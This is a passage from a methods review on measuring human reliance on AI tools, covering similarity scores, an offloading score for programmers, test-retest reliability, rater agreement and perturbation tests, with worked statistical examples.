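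Time spent with the tool is easier to log but harder to interpret. Copilot's log records events such as a suggestion appearing or a programmer accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues asked programmers to watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had done between these events. Based on these labels, the estimated time spent on Copilot was nearly twice as high as existing measures had suggested. Some of that time goes into checking, so a careful person may spend longer with the tool than someone who just pastes its answer. Time saved is no easier to interpret. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 people doing tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. Using AI to automate work slowed people down by 17.7%, largely because they had to verify and debug the results.

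The number of requests can also be a misleading measure of delegation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that the agent did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. An expert may thus hand over more work in fewer messages. Separating planning decisions from decisions about how to carry out the plan describes delegation better than counting messages does. In the same analysis, people made most of the planning decisions, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

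### Similarity to the AI's text

Researchers can also compare a person's text with the AI's. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. They measured reliance as cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 as the closest match. When people chose whether to see the AI's advice, 53% of the plans written with it had a similarity above 0.80, compared with 5% of those written without it. In a second experiment, where the researchers assigned the advice at random, the figures were 25% and 1%. Because of the random assignment, the 24-point difference is a fair estimate of the advice's effect on the group, but it can't be used to identify which people with similar plans would have written something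 similar anyway.

Colombatto and colleagues also removed an important step from each piece of advice. In the first experiment, 30% of the plans by people who declined the advice included the missing step, but only 15% of the plans by people who took it. Checking for the missing step is a useful addition to a similarity score because it indicates whether people thought beyond the text in front of them.

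Similarity scores need a baseline from people who never saw the AI's text. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people do two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every answer with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it.

| Average similarity to the suggestion | Writer had not seen it | Writer had seen it |
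|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 |

Similarity in meaning was 0.676 with a suggestion and 0.642 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores were high even without a suggestion because everyone was writing about the same story, so a high score alone does not show heavy borrowing.

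The increases came mostly from the analytical task, for which the AI supplied a complete answer. For the creative task, it supplied an outline, and only similarity in sentiment rose significantly. Yet more people said they had used the suggestion on the creative task (22) than on the analytical one (15). The measures seem to detect borrowed wording better than a borrowed plan. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for borrowing shown to be harmful.

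### Behavioural signs of overreliance

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in how people used a mouse and keyboard. They gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors and three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the person's work. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

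A browser extension logged people's actions, and Liu and colleagues divided the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds. They used software to group similar windows and then looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance. Five patterns emerged:

| Behaviour | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times, sometimes editing afterwards |
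| Starting (summary, trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task closely at the start |
| Consulting (ranking) | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled fast and pasted long blocks | Made small changes at precise places |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then gave in | No distinct pattern |

These patterns could eventually let software step in while someone is still working, which isn't possible with a score based on the finished work. But they are correlations, and Liu and colleagues list other possible causes, including the 15-minute time limits, low motivation and not knowing that chatbots make things up. They also say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The study gave each window the person's overreliance score for the whole task, so it can't show that anyone was overrelying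 during a particular minute.

The hesitation pattern, which comes from only nine people, may depend on the design of the experiment. Liu and colleagues instructed the chatbot to defend its wrong ranking with convincing reasons, so questioning it was unlikely to help. With a chatbot that admits its mistakes, the people who ask follow-up questions might rely on it least.

### How the offloading score works

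None of these measures estimates how much work the person would have done without the AI. The offloading score of Padmakumar and colleagues attempts this for programming, in five stages:

1. A program records the person's clicks and keypresses and takes screenshots.
2. Software developed by Wang and colleagues cuts the recording where the screen changes sharply. Language models then describe the pieces and merge related ones into steps, each of which has its own sub-goal, such as formatting a spreadsheet.
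3. A language model, GPT-5.2, identifies the steps in which the person used AI.
4. For each of those steps, the same model writes a list of steps that a person without AI would have taken to reach the same result. Its instructions are to match the size of the surrounding steps, so a single keystroke is too small and writing an entire file is too large.
5. The score compares n, the number of steps in the recording, with m, the number after the replacement.

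offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a recording has 10 steps, and the person used AI in two of them. The model replaces one of those steps with 9 human steps and the other with 5. The workflow without AI then has 8 + 9 + 5 = 22 steps, and the score is (22 − 10) / 22 = 0.55. By this estimate, the AI saved the person 55% of the steps.

Replacing one step with nine is realistic. In one published example, a programmer accepted an AI's changes to make a web page fit a phone screen. The model replaced that step with nine, including finding the style files, editing them, testing the page at different widths and committing the result.

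The formula can be rewritten to show what drives the score. If p is the share of recorded steps that involved AI and k is the average number of human steps that replace each one, then:

offloading score = p(k − 1) / (1 + p(k − 1))

In the example, p is 0.2 and k is 7, which gives 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55 again. The recording provides evidence about p, but k is the language model's estimate of something that never happened. The method also requires at least one replacement step for every AI-assisted step, so the score can't go below zero even when using the AI adds work, such as when someone spends three steps prompting and correcting it to do a one-step job.

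Padmakumar and colleagues add two sets of labels that describe how people used the AI but do not affect the score. Process labels record whether the person wanted the AI to do high-level planning, carry out a task, give feedback, coordinate the work, or do something else. Output-use labels record whether the person reused the result directly, adapted it, questioned or debugged it, or rejected it. GPT-5.2 assigns both sets and agreed with human labels about 80% of the time.

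The labels can distinguish between people with the same score, such as a programmer who asks for a plan and adapts it and one who asks for finished code and pastes it in. But the output-use labels depend only on visible actions. "Reject" means that later steps show no clear trace of the output, so the label also applies to someone who learned from an answer without visibly using it.

### Do the replacement steps hold up?

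To check whether the replacement steps are plausible, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the programmers in their study to look at five AI-assisted steps from their own recordings and rate whether the human alternative was a reasonable way to reach the same goal. About 85% of the ratings were 3 or more on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). But 3 is the midpoint, so the share of ratings that were 4 or 5, just over 60%, is a better estimate of how often people agreed.

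The other evidence comes from recordings that Wang and colleagues had made of people doing four short programming tasks. The language model wrote five workflows for each task from the instructions alone. Padmakumar and colleagues measured how similar each one was to the human workflows for the same task and for the other three. The generated workflows were more similar to those for the same task (p ≈ 0.000001). This is about the smallest p-value the test can produce with 20 workflows, which suggests that all 20 were more similar to the human workflows for their own task. However, the 20 workflows covered only four tasks, and if each task counted as one observation, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06.

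A more serious limitation is that resemblance to the right task is weak evidence that a description has the right number of steps. A five-step and a fifteen-step description of building a login page would both resemble a human's account of that task more than an account of fixing a database. The programmers' ratings have the same weakness, because a reasonable way to reach a goal may still have twice as many steps as the usual way.

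The number of steps matters a great deal. In one group of programmers, recordings averaged about 150 steps, of which about 17 involved AI. For a recording of that size, the score depends on the average replacement length as follows:

| Human steps per AI-assisted step (k) | Steps without AI (m) | Offloading score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 201 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 269 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 337 | 0.55 |

All three versions could pass both tests. If the model overestimates by the same factor for everyone, comparisons between people may still be sound, but 0.44 would not mean "44% of the work". If it overestimates more for some kinds of work than for others, the comparisons also become less accurate.

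A better test would count the steps people take to do the same jobs without AI and compare those counts with the model's. The recordings by Wang and colleagues could be a starting point, but about a quarter of the human activity in them involved AI tools, so researchers would have to remove those cases first.

Work can also be counted twice. In another published example, a programmer asked an AI how to add a recipe search to a web page and read its plan. The model replaced the question and the reading with steps for building and testing the whole feature. If the programmer then built the feature by hand, the recording already contained those steps, and the AI got credit for saving work that the programmer did.

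Rejected output raises the same concern. Someone who discards the AI's code and writes their own has saved little or nothing, yet Padmakumar and colleagues found that replacements for rejected output were about as long as those for output that people reused directly. Rejections made up 16% of the labelled interactions in one group and 23% in the other, so the effect on scores may not be small. The longest replacements were for steps in which people debugged or challenged the output. These steps may have been harder parts of the job, but they can give a sceptical user a higher score than someone who pastes in all of the AI's output.

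### Steps, effort and the average user

Padmakumar and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of cognitive effort that a person offloads, and they use steps to measure effort, but steps vary widely in difficulty. Suppose two programmers each have a 10-step recording with one AI-assisted step. The first had the AI choose the structure of a database, which would otherwise have taken two steps and a morning of thought. The second had it tidy a page layout, which would otherwise have taken eight easy steps and ten minutes. The first programmer scores 1/11 = 0.09 and the second 7/17 = 0.41, although the first handed over far more thinking.

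Thinking is especially easy to miss because it leaves few traces on a screen. Some steps derived from the recordings had descriptions such as "No meaningful action visible", and Padmakumar and colleagues removed these before the analysis. Some of the removed steps may have been breaks, but in others the person may have been thinking through the hardest part of the work.

The size of a step is also somewhat arbitrary. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, making a presentation can be one step or several, such as setting up the software and creating the slides, down to single clicks. Splitting every step in half, including the replacements, leaves the score unchanged. But if only the replacements in the 10-step example were split in half, into 18 and 10 steps, the score would rise from 0.55 to 26/36 = 0.72. Checks of the software by Wang and colleagues found that 92.8% of the steps in human workflows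 matched their descriptions and 83.8% were distinct from neighbouring steps. The second figure suggests that roughly one step in six could be a duplicate or an unnecessary split, which would change the count.

The replacement steps are meant to show what an average user would have done, rather than the person in the recording. Padmakumar and colleagues chose this because it makes the method reusable, and because a short recording is a noisy measure of someone's abilities. The model's instructions refer only to "a human" and specify no level of skill, so the average user's skill level depends on the model. An expert and a beginner with identical recordings get identical scores, even if the expert could have done the AI's part in three steps and the beginner would have needed fifteen. The score is therefore better suited to comparing groups with similar skills than to judging an individual.

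The average user is least useful as a stand-in for someone who could not have done the task alone. In one cluster of 11 programmers with moderate to high scores, five said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Suppose one of them has a 10-step recording, and the model replaces the single AI-assisted step with five human steps. The score is 4/14 = 0.29. If the programmer would really have needed 20 steps, most of them spent on tutorials, the score should be 19/29 = 0.66. If they would have given up, the finished product would have lacked the feature, so there is no workflow to compare. The programmer then depended on the AI completely for that feature, but 0.29 suggests fairly light reliance because it measures how much work a capable person would have saved.

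Padmakumar and colleagues present the ratings and the task comparison as evidence of content validity, which they define as whether a metric "captures the construct it is intended to measure". Psychometricians would usually call that construct validity. Content validity in the older sense is how fully a measure covers its construct, and plausible replacement steps are only a small part of that. To test coverage, researchers would have to list the ways people hand over work and check that each one changes the score. Some probably would not. For example, the recording would not show a programmer using a phone to ask a chatbot for advice. A programmer who stops double-checking their own code because an AI will review it later may also save effort that no replacement step represents.

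## Whether a score repeats

Suppose a firm scores its programmers' reliance on an AI tool, and one gets 0.70 and another 0.40. The gap may reflect a lasting difference between the two, but it may also come from the tasks they worked on, the day of the measurement, or the person who labelled the recordings. Researchers have a separate test for each of these sources of error. Rerunning an automated scorer on the same recording can't replace these tests, because it doesn't show whether the programmer would behave the same way again.

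### Choosing a coefficient

| Source of error | What the researcher does | Usual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions | Measures the same people again later | Test-retest correlation or intraclass correlation |
| Trials | Compares two halves of one session | Split-half correlation, adjusted for length |
| Raters who choose categories | Has two people label the same material | Cohen's kappa |
| Raters who give numbers | Has several people rate the same material | Intraclass correlation |

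The test-retest correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores on two occasions. It ignores any shift that affects everyone equally. If five people score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in March and each scores 0.2 higher in April, the correlation is a perfect 1, although nobody's score repeated. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement counts the shift as error:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between occasions + residual variance)

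Here the ICC is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.020 + 0) = 0.56. Someone who only wants to know which people rely most on AI can use the ordinary correlation. A firm with a fixed cutoff needs the ICC, because a cutoff of 0.55 would flag one of these people in March and three in April.

A split-half test needs only one session. The researcher scores the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials separately and correlates the results. For RAIR, the researcher splits only the trials in which the person's initial answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct. Comparing the first half of a session with the second is riskier, because people may learn something about the AI as the session goes on.

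The result also depends on the split. Revelle and Condon tried all 126 ways of dividing ten questions about anxiety into two halves and got reliabilities from .66 to .92, with an average of .87. Averaging over many random splits is therefore better than reporting one.

A measure can be consistent within a session but unstable over time. In Revelle and Condon's data, mood questions had a one-session reliability of at least .83, but scores two days apart correlated at less than .40. An impulsivity scale showed the reverse, with a one-session reliability of only .51 but a correlation of .70 over two to four weeks.

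### How many trials a score needs

When each trial is a yes-or-no outcome, such as switching to the AI's answer or not, the error can be calculated in advance. If a person's true rate is p and the score comes from n trials, then:

error variance = p(1 − p) / n

With a true rate of 0.5 and 6 trials, the error variance is 0.25 / 6 = 0.042. If people's true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, the true variance is 0.0225. The reliability is then 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.042) = 0.35, so about two thirds of the variance in the scores is noise.

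| Relevant trials | Reliability | Likely scores (95%) for a true rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 45 | 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

These reliabilities are slightly too low, because rates further from 0.5 have less error. Allowing for that raises the reliability for 6 trials from 0.35 to 0.37.

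The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answers without requiring the variances. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 6 trials to 24 makes k = 4, so the new reliability is (4 × 0.35) / (1 + 3 × 0.35) = 0.68. The formula also converts the correlation between two halves of a test into a reliability for the whole test. Two halves of 3 trials each would correlate at about 0.21, and doubling the length gives 0.42 / 1.21 = 0.35 for all 6 trials.

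A reliance score often uses far fewer trials than the participant completed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), each participant did 50 prediction tasks with AI advice, but RAIR and RSR used only the tasks where the participant initially disagreed with the AI. If Person A from the hotel-review example did 50 tasks, RAIR would depend on about 11 of them and RSR on only 6. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each participant had 30 problems and an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so only about 9 or 11 recommendations were wrong. The overreliance score used only the wrong recommendations that the participant had initially disagreed with. These counts can be enough to compare group averages, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over many participants, but they are too small to rank people.

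The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, though research on advice from people gives it some support. In *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, 2017), 191 students estimated 100 airline distances, each time with another person's estimate as advice. The average weight of advice was 0.22, and the standard deviation between students was 0.14. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025), students estimated rainfall with advice from a simulated colleague. Over 12 trials, the standard deviation was 0.15 among German students and 0.17 among Chinese students.

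Those figures include some measurement error, so the true differences are a little smaller. They also describe the weight of advice, and rates of switching between fixed answers may vary more or less. With 6 trials, reliability would be 0.19 assuming a true standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.60 assuming one of 0.25, so anyone planning a study should estimate the spread from a pilot.

### What a noisy score does to results

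Noise makes extreme scores, on average, more extreme than the true rates behind them. Suppose an employee switches to the AI's answer in 5 of 6 disagreements, a rate of 0.83, when the group average is 0.50. With a reliability of 0.35, the best estimate of the employee's true rate is 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.33 = 0.62. If the employer sends the highest scorers on a course and tests them again, employees with this score will drop to about 0.62 on average even if the course had no effect.

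Revelle and Condon mention the same illusion in pilot training, where poor performances tend to be followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones. This can convince people that punishment works and praise does harm. The employer can avoid the mistake by leaving a random half of the high scorers untrained and comparing the two halves.

Noise also weakens correlations with other measures, which psychologists call attenuation:

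observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose reliance truly correlates at −0.60 with how well programmers understand their own code, and the test of understanding has a reliability of 0.80. If the reliance score is based on 6 trials and has a reliability of 0.35, the expected correlation is −0.60 × √(0.35 × 0.80) = −0.32. With 24 trials, it is −0.44. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, a study would need about 76 people with 6 trials each, or about 38 people with 24 trials each.

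Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but any error in the reliability estimate also affects the result. If they took the reliability of the 6-trial score to be 0.20, they would correct a correlation of −0.32 to −0.79. Revelle and Condon also report a dispute about whether to make the correction. Schmidt and Hunter recommend it routinely in some settings, while Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider it a mistake because the "true score" in the formula may not be what the researcher wants to measure.

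The formula helps to judge whether a person's reliance on advice carries over from one task to another. In two further experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people estimated both airline distances and the body weights of people in photographs, with 20 advised trials for each task. Their average weights of advice on the two tasks correlated at .49 among 251 people and .56 among 351. If each average had a reliability of .80, the corrected correlations would be .61 and .70. These correlations are substantial, but both tasks involved estimating numbers in the same session, and the correlation between quite different tasks could be weaker.

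Differences between two scores are especially noisy. Comparing RAIR with 1 − RSR shows how well a person tells good advice from bad, but people who switch often probably do so for both kinds of advice, so the two rates tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting one from the other removes much of the true variation and keeps the error from both. If the two scores have equal variances, then:

reliability of a difference = (sum of the two reliabilities − 2 × their correlation) / (2 × (1 − their correlation))

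If two scores each have a reliability of 0.68 and their correlation is 0.50, the difference between them has a reliability of only (1.36 − 1.00) / 1.00 = 0.36. A study can therefore give a fairly reliable measure of how often people switch but an unreliable measure of their judgement.

### A two-week retest of advice taking

In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) tested the same people twice, two weeks apart. They recruited 43 people in Basel, and 39 completed both sessions. The advice came from a human, so the results are only indirect evidence about reliance on AI.

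Participants bet on one of two colours in each of 153 trials. A pie chart showed the true chances of winning, and a video showed an adviser holding up one of the colours. The videos came from an earlier game in which the adviser sometimes tried to help another player and sometimes tried to deceive them. The adviser was consistently helpful at first, but later alternated between helpful and unhelpful.

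Karvelis and colleagues calculated several scores from people's choices. Accuracy was the share of trials in which people chose the more likely colour. Advice taking, a form of agreement fraction, was the share in which they followed the adviser. Other scores measured how often people kept their strategy of trusting or distrusting the adviser after a win, and how often they changed it after a loss.

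| Score | ICC over two weeks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 |
| Keeping a strategy after a win | 0.52 |
| Advice taking (overall and in each phase) | below 0.5 |
| Changing strategy after a loss | below 0.5 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one from 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate. The estimated ICCs are imprecise because the sample had only 39 people. At that size, an ICC of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

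Too few trials can't fully explain the low reliability of the advice-taking score. With 153 trials, the error variance from chance alone is at most about 0.0016. If people's true rates had differed with a standard deviation of 0.15, reliability could still have been 0.93. Either people differed far less than that or their behaviour changed between sessions.

The team also fitted a mathematical model of how people learn about an adviser, estimating seven quantities for each person, including the weight given to the adviser compared with the pie chart. Only decision noise, which measures how randomly people choose, had an ICC above 0.5, at 0.56. The lowest ICC, 0.04, was for a quantity that controls how strongly beliefs about the adviser's changeability affect learning. Excluding four influential participants raised it to 0.40, which shows that a few people can substantially change such estimates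 in a small sample.

To find out how much of this was measurement error, Karvelis and colleagues simulated 39 participants with known values doing the task, then fitted the model to their choices. Without measurement error, the estimates would match the known values perfectly. The match was about 0.5 or lower for three of the seven quantities and above 0.7 for the other four, the highest being 0.96. Since the simulated participants did not change, these figures are the most a retest could achieve. The real retest figures were well below them for all seven quantities, so changes in participants' behaviour had probably lowered the figures too.

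Practice accounted for little of the change. People followed the adviser more in the second session without becoming more accurate, but this average increase lowered the ICCs of the affected model estimates by only 0.02 to 0.03. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that passing states such as mood, motivation and energy contributed, but they did not measure them. Some people may also have changed strategy. Participants did one session in a brain scanner and the other with electrodes on their heads, which may have added some error.

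People might behave more consistently with an AI whose accuracy stays the same than with a human adviser who may be lying. But retests of measures of reliance on AI are hard to find. Padmakumar and colleagues recorded each programmer on only one task, so their data can't show whether an offloading score would repeat a fortnight later. Until someone runs that test, an individual's score is best read as describing one session.

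### Why a good experiment can rank people badly

Hedge, Powell and Sumner named this problem the reliability paradox in 2018. In Karvelis and colleagues' summary of their argument, researchers have mostly refined cognitive tasks to produce strong group effects, which often means that people differ little from one another. Small differences between people make the effect of a condition easier to detect, but they also leave little true variance, which lowers the reliability coefficient.

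The following invented example compares two tasks. In both, a new interface raises the average switch rate from 0.40 to 0.60, different people use each interface, and everyone has 24 relevant trials. The tasks differ only in how much people's true switch rates vary.

| | People react alike | People react differently |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true rates | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Error variance | 0.010 | 0.010 |
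| Effect of interface, in standard deviations of the scores | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Reliability of individual scores | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The task on the left is better for comparing the interfaces but almost useless for comparing people. The study by Karvelis and colleagues partly fits this pattern. As a group, participants rated the adviser as more helpful when it actually was, so the task worked as intended, but most individual scores repeated poorly.

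A reliance score can differ significantly between conditions even if it can't reliably rank individuals, so a low retest correlation is not a reason to reject a measure for comparing groups.

### Error or real change?

A low retest correlation may mean that the measure is noisy or that people changed. Repeating the measure almost immediately helps separate the two, because people have little time to change. In Revelle and Condon's data, two measurements of anxious mood correlated at .85 within a session and at .36 two days apart. Dividing .36 by .85 gives an estimate of .42 for the stability of the mood itself, so most of the drop came from changes in mood.

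Repeating a reliance test immediately is awkward because people remember the puzzles and the AI's answers. A split-half test within each session can estimate measurement error instead. If the split-half reliability is 0.80 in both sessions and the scores correlate at 0.48 between sessions, the attenuation formula gives 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 as the correlation between people's true scores. Because this correlation is below 1, some people's reliance has changed relative to other people's.

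Another design uses three sessions. If reliability is the same each time, and each change is independent of earlier ones, then:

reliability = (correlation of sessions 1 and 2 × correlation of sessions 2 and 3) / correlation of sessions 1 and 3

Suppose neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.56, and the first and third at 0.45. The reliability is 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.45 = 0.70, and the true scores correlate at 0.80 from one session to the next. With only two sessions, the researcher would see the 0.56 but couldn't separate measurement error from real change. Karvelis and colleagues point out another advantage of a third session for their own task. People may be suspicious or confused the first time, so the second and third sessions may be a fairer test than the first and second.

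If people's reliance varies from day to day, adding sessions improves reliability more than adding trials to a single session. Suppose the variance of people's long-run rates is 0.0225 and day-to-day variation adds 0.010. A single session of 48 relevant trials has a reliability of 0.60, while two sessions of 24 have a reliability of 0.69. A single session could not exceed 0.69 however many trials it had, because more trials on the same day don't reduce day-to-day variation.

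Changes in the tasks are easier to control. Researchers can prepare two sets of similar difficulty and give half of the participants each set first, so that a difference between the sets is not mistaken for a change in people. Even within one session, people given different tasks may appear to differ when they don't. *Adjust for Trust* used ten sequences of problems for each task setting, so some of the variation between participants may come from the problems they got. Schultze and Chen gave every student in their cross-national experiment the same measurements and advice, and noted that this may have reduced such variation.

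Experience with the experimental format can also change a score, though the effect may be small. In the airline experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 86 of the 191 students had taken part in similar research before. The average weight of advice was 0.22 whether or not those students were included.

A company may replace an AI model between sessions, a complication that did not arise in older research on advice. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this by showing recorded advice or keeping a fixed version of the model. In a workplace, they could leave a random half of the staff on the old model for a while. If scores fell by 0.02 in the group with the old model and by 0.12 in the group with the new one, the new model would account for about 0.10 of the 0.12 fall, and ordinary change over time for the rest.

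A score can also become less reliable when the AI improves, even if the people don't change. When the AI was right 80% of the time, Person A had 12 tasks out of 100 in which their initial answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong. If the AI improves to 95%, wrong advice becomes a quarter as common, and Person A might have only 3 such tasks. Under the same assumptions as before, the reliability of RSR falls from 0.52 to 0.21. A firm that kept using the same 100 tasks might conclude that its staff had become erratic, when in fact the AI now gave too few wrong answers for a reliable score.

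### Agreement between raters

Some measures depend on people's judgement of what happened in a recording. Padmakumar and colleagues hired six professional programmers to check the labels that accompany the offloading score. They sampled 100 steps from the recordings for each set of labels, and two of the programmers labelled each step independently. The pairs agreed on 78% of the process labels (the kind of help someone wanted) and 84% of the output-use labels (what they did with the result).

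Two people will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators mark which steps in a recording involved AI, and each marks 10% of them. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of steps. An observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

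Padmakumar and colleagues report kappas of 0.803 for the process labels and 0.854 for the output-use labels. Both are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible for an ordinary, unweighted kappa calculated from the same labels. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement cannot be negative, so kappa cannot exceed the observed agreement. A kappa of 0.803 with 78% agreement would require chance agreement of about −12%. If the annotators had used all four categories equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, and the kappas would be 0.71 and 0.79.

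Weighting could explain the result, because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and can exceed the raw agreement. Weighting would make some sense for the output-use labels, which run roughly from direct reuse to rejection, but much less for the process labels, which have no natural order. Averaging separate kappas for different pairs of annotators could also produce the result if the pairs labelled different numbers of steps. Or one of the figures may be wrong. Padmakumar and colleagues call the statistic Cohen's kappa and mention neither weights nor averaging, so the raw percentages are safer to quote.

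The language model agreed with the "majority human label" about 80% of the time, but there is no majority when two annotators disagree, as they did on 22 of the 100 process labels and 16 of the 100 output-use labels. If the researchers left those steps out, they tested the model only on steps that people found easy to label, and its accuracy on the harder ones could be considerably lower.

When raters give numbers, such as how many steps a person would have needed without AI, the ICC for absolute agreement is the right choice. An ordinary correlation would be perfect if one rater always counted twice as many steps as the other, even though that difference would greatly change the offloading score.

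## Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, the researcher deliberately edits the input and checks whether the score responds as it should. A sensitivity test uses an edit that should raise or lower reliance, and the score should move in the same direction. This test is needed because a score can be perfectly repeatable and still not respond when a person's reliance changes. In a stability test, the researcher changes something that should not matter, such as the wording of a description, and checks whether the score stays the same.

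Both tests can use existing records, so they cost much less than a new experiment. Suppose a tool estimates what share of an essay came from an AI. Replacing an AI paragraph with one the writer wrote should lower the score, and changing the line spacing should not affect it.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, defined the two tests for automatic measures of the quality of AI outputs:

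sensitivity = worsened outputs that get a lower score / all worsened outputs

stability = 1 − average absolute change in score after an irrelevant edit

Their measures had a sensitivity of 81.0% to 97.8%, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Both formulas compare each item with its own edited version. Padmakumar and colleagues adopted the tests for the offloading score, their estimate of the share of work steps that an AI tool saved, but reported the results for the whole group.

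### Why the offloading score had to fall

To test sensitivity, Padmakumar and colleagues randomly selected 5%, 10% or 20% of the AI-assisted steps and replaced each with the alternative human steps their language model had written for it. The mean score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9% respectively, and all three drops were statistically significant.

They read this as evidence that the score responds to real reductions in AI use. But their formula implies a fall of roughly this kind, whether or not the human steps are realistic. The score is (m − n) / m. Putting some of the human steps into the recording makes n, the number of recorded steps, larger. It leaves m, the number of steps without AI, unchanged, because m included them already. Each AI-assisted step contributes a saving to m − n, and the edit removes the savings of the chosen steps. If the researcher chooses a fraction f at random,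 an average of f of the total saving disappears:

expected score after the edit = (1 − f) × original score

Padmakumar and colleagues do not give this derivation, but it agrees with the earlier 10-step example, where replacements of 9 and 5 steps gave a score of 12/22 = 0.55. Replacing the first step gives (22 − 18) / 22 = 0.18, and replacing the second gives (22 − 14) / 22 = 0.36. The average is 0.27, half the original score, as expected when f is one half.

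| AI-assisted steps replaced | Fall implied by the formula | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 12.9% |

The first two results are close to the values the formula gives, but the third is well below. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because the recordings averaged only 17 or 18 AI-assisted steps, and 5% of 17 is less than one step. A program that rounded down but always replaced at least one step would replace 1, 1 and 3 of the 17 steps, or 5.9%, 5.9% and 17.6%.

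Chance is unlikely to explain the rest. The 40 recordings contained about 700 AI-assisted steps, so if the standard deviation of the savings per step is about equal to their mean, the fall at the 20% level has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that the language model wrote new alternatives for the remaining AI-assisted steps after each edit. It might have written more and smaller steps to match the detailed human steps nearby, which would have raised the score again.

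The test mainly checks that the software calculates the score correctly. If the language model had chosen the length of each replacement at random, the expected falls in score would have been the same. Statistical significance adds little, because nobody's score could have risen with the original replacements kept in place. The test therefore can't show whether the replacements have the right number of steps, which is the main uncertainty about the score.

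### Similar averages, different people

Padmakumar and colleagues tested stability by calculating everyone's score five times. The first two runs used different settings for how much the language model reasoned before answering. The third used a smaller model, and the last two used recordings in which a model had reworded 20% of the steps. The researchers concluded that the score was stable because the means, medians and quartiles were similar each time.

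Similar distributions are compatible with large changes in individual scores, as this invented example shows:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Programmer 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Programmer 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Programmer 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The two distributions are identical, but every score changed by 0.30. The correlation between the runs is −0.60, so an employer who used the second run would send the wrong people for training.

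The stability formula from *AutoMetrics* would catch this, since it gives 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, but the result needs a baseline. The published group comparison implies that offloading scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If a second run only shuffled the scores among people, the average change would be about 0.22 and the stability about 0.78, which looks respectable even though the scores would carry no information about individuals. Ryan and colleagues compared their own results with a baseline of random scores.

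In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a language model read fans' comments and predicted their ratings of an experience, three times for each of 11,020 sessions. The distributions from different runs were so close that changing the ratings of about 0.5% of sessions would have made them match. Yet any two runs disagreed on about 13% of sessions, and 19.1% of sessions did not get the same rating in all three runs. Nearly all the changes were of one point and may be harmless, but comparing the distributions alone could not have shown how large the changes were.

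### Agreement for each person

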